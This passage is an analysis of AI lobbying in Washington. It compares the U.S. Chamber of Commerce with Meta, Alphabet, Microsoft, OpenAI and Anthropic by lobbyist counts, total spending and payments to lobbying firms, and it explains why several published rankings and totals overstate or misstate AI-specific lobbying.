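| Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan | New |
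| Executive Order 14110 | New since 2023, though revoked in January 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | New; listed both as a bill and as a law to implement |
| NO FAKES Act | New |
| SANDBOX Act and Chip Security Act | New |
| AI for Main Street Act and AI-WISE Act | New |
| CREATE AI Act | Kept, with a new bill number on the TEC page only |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Kept on the TEC page; dropped from the SCI page |
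| 2020 draft memorandum on regulating AI | Kept |
| "Artificial intelligence regulation, standards, research and development" | Kept |
| EU AI Act | Kept on the trade page; dropped from the TEC page |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Dropped |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Dropped |
| AI Disclosure Act | Dropped |
| Bills on AI in elections | Dropped |

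## How the Chamber compares with technology companies and AI laboratories

The Chamber has more AI lobbyists than Microsoft or Meta in published counts, and it reports more federal lobbying than any technology company. But it lobbies on far more subjects, so it could lead on both measures without doing the most lobbying on AI.

### AI lobbyists

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, put the Chamber first in two rankings of organizations by number of AI lobbyists. *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) covers 2023, and the later *Generative Influence* covers 2025.

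| Rank | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 81 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 91 |
| 2 | Intuit, 64 | Microsoft, 63 |
| 3 | Microsoft, 60 | Meta, 55 |
| 4 | Business Roundtable, 42 | Intuit, 51 |
| 5 | Amazon, 35 | Amazon and Adobe, 48 each |

The 2025 list continues down to organizations with 28 AI lobbyists, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it.

For the first report, Public Citizen searched House lobbying disclosures for "artificial intelligence," "(AI)," "autonomous" and "facial recognition," then removed false matches. It counted each lobbyist-client pair once per year, so someone who lobbied for both Apple and Oracle would add two to the national total. The Chamber is a single client, so its 81 lobbyists are 81 different people. The report included lobbyists however little of their work involved AI. For the second report, Public Citizen searched for AI, autonomous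 vehicles and systems, data centers, and a few related terms, such as "large language model."

The Chamber's counts of 81 and 91 are not strictly comparable because the later search added data centers, but the change probably made little difference. With the new terms, Public Citizen found 2,210 individual AI lobbyists for 2023, about 3 percent more than the 2,136 in its original report. The effect on the Chamber may be even smaller, since at least three of its four TEC pages for 2025 don't mention data centers. The Chamber's count therefore probably did rise, but perhaps only because it employed more lobbyists or mentioned AI on more pages.

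The total number of pairings rose 79 percent, from 3,410 in 2023 to 6,110 in 2025, while the Chamber's count rose 12 percent. Meta was outside the top ten in 2023, when the tenth-ranked organization had 29 lobbyists, but had 55 in 2025. The Chamber had little room to grow. Legis1 counts 95 in-house lobbyists at the Chamber in 2025, so Public Citizen's count of 91 includes nearly all of them, even if a few of the 91 worked for outside firms.

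It is very unlikely that nearly everyone at the Chamber worked seriously on AI. The count is so high because the Chamber mentions AI on long pages that list dozens of people, such as the TEC and trade pages.

The copyright page of the *Lobbying Report* for the fourth quarter of 2025 names 34 lobbyists, and two of its roughly 35 entries concern AI. The budget page, which covers spending bills, air traffic control and visas for seasonal workers, names the same 34 people. They do not include Crenshaw, Richards or Blanco, the lobbyists most likely to work mainly on AI. The *Lobbying Report* for the previous quarter shows the same pattern.

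Large technology companies have about as many lobbyists as the Chamber. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 88 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 86 for Meta in the first quarter of 2026, on all subjects. According to Legis1, the Chamber named 87 in its report for the third quarter of 2025. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* counted 89 at Meta for all of 2025. The 55 Meta lobbyists that Public Citizen counted as working on AI are about 62 percent of that total, compared with about 95 percent for the Chamber. Taken literally, these percentages would mean that AI occupies a larger share of the Chamber's lobbyists than of Meta's, which is hard to believe because Meta builds AI models.

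The 2025 list also has the American Hospital Association tied with Nvidia at 28 AI lobbyists each, and Intuit, which makes tax software, ahead of Google. Public Citizen notes beside its ranking that these lobbyists work on many issues. The ranking is decent evidence that an organization with many lobbyists has an interest in AI, but poor evidence of how much those lobbyists work on it.

### Total spending

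The next table gives total federal lobbying spending on all subjects. The Chamber's annual figures come from OpenSecrets for 2024 and Legis1 for 2025.

| Organization | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $19.08 million in Q4 alone | $76.38 million | $71.2 million | — |
| Meta | about $19.2 million | $24.4 million | $26.29 million | $5.9 million in Q3 |
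| Amazon | — | slightly more than in 2025 | $17.89 million | — |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $14.5 million | $14.8 million | $16.62 million | about $6.5 million in the first half |
| Microsoft | about $10.6 million | $10.4 million | $10.1 million | about $5 million in the first half |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | $1.2 million in Q2 |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | about $1.2 million in the first half | $1.97 million in Q2 |

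Most of the company figures for 2025 come from Issue One. *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* (Minkin, 2025) gives the 2024 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, and their 2023 figures are calculated from the percentage changes in that article. The Amazon figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives both laboratories' totals for 2023 and 2024.

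For 2026, the Meta figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the laboratories' second-quarter figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The half-year figures come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. According to that summary, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate in the table is based on this increase.

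Trackers report different totals for the same company. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet at $13.10 million for 2025, about $3.5 million less than Issue One's figure. The lower figure may cover only Google's own reports, which would fit the roughly $6.5 million Google reported for half of 2026. Issue One may also include outside firms or sister companies.

The figures for the AI companies show a similar gap. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added the income that outside lobbying firms reported, which could count some fees twice.

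These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between the Chamber and the technology companies. The Chamber's $71.2 million for 2025 is almost exactly the combined total Issue One found for eight technology companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Amazon. Sludge (2026) counts more than $105 million for 11 large technology companies, an average of less than $10 million each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller AI developer, spent a combined $2.71 million in 2024, less than 4 percent of the Chamber's total.

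The Chamber's total is nearly three times Meta's mainly because the Chamber lobbies for businesses of every kind. Its use of Method C may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Some of the companies in the table may also be Chamber members, so part of the Chamber's total could come from technology companies.

The totals also measure different things. An AI laboratory sells little besides AI, so most of its lobbying concerns AI in some way, even when the subject sounds unrelated. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stan. OpenAI's $2.99 million total is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of what it spent on AI lobbying in 2025.

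Meta's lobbying is harder to judge because the company also has social networks to protect. Technology companies lobbied in 2024 on subjects including children's online safety, privacy, broadband, patents and the debate over open and closed AI models (Axios, 2025). Axios put the industry's total lobbying spending at $85.6 million that year, up from $68 million in 2023, and AI can account for only part of the increase.

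The Chamber's total is the least informative of all about AI spending, since it covers at least 31 issue pages a quarter. Its AI spending in 2025 was below $71.2 million, but that limit is too loose to be useful.

Changes in total spending are also weaker evidence about AI lobbying for the Chamber than for OpenAI. OpenAI's spending rose more than elevenfold between 2023 and 2025, partly because it hired its first federal lobbyists only in November 2023. That increase is good evidence that it lobbied more on AI. The Chamber's total fell slightly from 2024 to 2025, but its AI work could have doubled or halved in that time without visibly changing the total.

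### Splitting the Chamber's total

An even split like the one Congress.wiki uses would attribute about $2.5 million to AI for the first quarter of 2025. That is $19.34 million divided over 31 pages, or about $624,000 a page, with four pages assigned to AI.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending almost doubled to $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026, from $560,000 a year earlier. There is no evidence that the Chamber outspent OpenAI on AI by more than four to one, a ratio that comes from comparing the $2.5 million with that $560,000.

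The choice of four pages is arbitrary. AI appears on at least five pages of that report, which would raise the estimate to $3.1 million, and adding the two pages on self-driving vehicles would raise it to $4.4 million. There is also no reason to think that all the spending on a page with an AI entry went to AI. An equal split across pages would attribute $624,000 to AI for the trade page, even though most of that page's lobbyists probably worked on tariffs.

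Dividing the Chamber's spending by lobbyists instead of pages gives no better an estimate of what it spent on AI. In the third quarter of 2025 the Chamber reported $13.65 million and 87 in-house lobbyists. If three of them worked full time on AI and nobody else worked on it, an equal share per lobbyist would put AI spending at about $470,000. If instead AI lobbyists made up the same share of the staff as in Public Citizen's count, 91 out of 95, the estimate would be about $13 million, nearly 30 times as much. Both estimates use the same filing, but neither includes evidence of how the lobbyists spent their time, which is needed to settle the question.

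### Counts of organizations

OpenSecrets, which counts organizations instead of lobbyists, found that 458 lobbied on AI in 2023, 648 in 2024 and 774 in 2025. The Chamber counts as one organization in each year, the same as a start-up with a single lobbyist, so these figures show how widely interest in AI has spread but not the Chamber's share of the lobbying.

The increase from 458 to 648 is 41 percent, not the 141 percent that TechCrunch reported. Someone probably forgot to subtract 100 percent, since 648 is 141 percent of 458. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was about 19 percent.

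Part-year counts can also mislead. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gave 460 organizations for 2023 and 462 for 2024, but the 2024 count was made before the year ended. *AI Lobby Expands* reported that the number had already risen more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024. The Financial Times, as summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), found more than 500 organizations in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier.

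Public Citizen counted more than 1,000 clients in 2025, while OpenSecrets counted 774. The difference is probably largely due to their search terms. OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence," while Public Citizen would also include a company that mentioned only data centers or autonomous vehicles.

The wider search may not explain the whole gap. About 90 percent of the lobbyists in Public Citizen's 2025 count matched the search for AI itself. If the same were true of clients, roughly 900 would remain without the extra terms, still well above 774. The two groups may also clean the data or combine related companies differently. Public Citizen merges many subsidiaries with their parents, such as the self-driving company Waymo with Google, which lowers its count and makes the remaining gap slightly harder to explain.

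Organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying that year, according to OpenSecrets. As Public Citizen explains, that total covers their lobbying on all issues, though people have misread it as the amount spent on AI. The Chamber lobbied on AI in 2023, so the figure should include everything it spent on federal lobbying that year, including on issues such as railroads. Its $19.08 million for the fourth quarter alone would be 2 percent of the total.

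### Payments to lobbying firms

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, has tried to measure AI lobbying in dollars. Its analysis *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. An earlier analysis, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), put the first three quarters at almost $92 million, which is consistent with the annual figure.

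Bloomberg Government calculated these totals by searching filings for more than 30 keywords and adding up what clients paid the firms. The keywords include "machine learning" and "chatbot," but also "big data," "internet of things," "robotics" and "smart glasses," so some of the matches may have little to do with current AI policy. Bloomberg Government acknowledges that it counts the full payment when a filing covers several issues, because firms don't have to itemize it. The $130 million is therefore more than those firms earned for AI work alone.

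The total also understates AI lobbying as a whole because it excludes organizations that file for themselves. It therefore omits nearly all of the Chamber's spending and most of the work that large technology companies do in-house. The Chamber paid three outside firms roughly $400,000. Even if all of that counted as AI work, the Chamber would rank below the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which paid $1 million.
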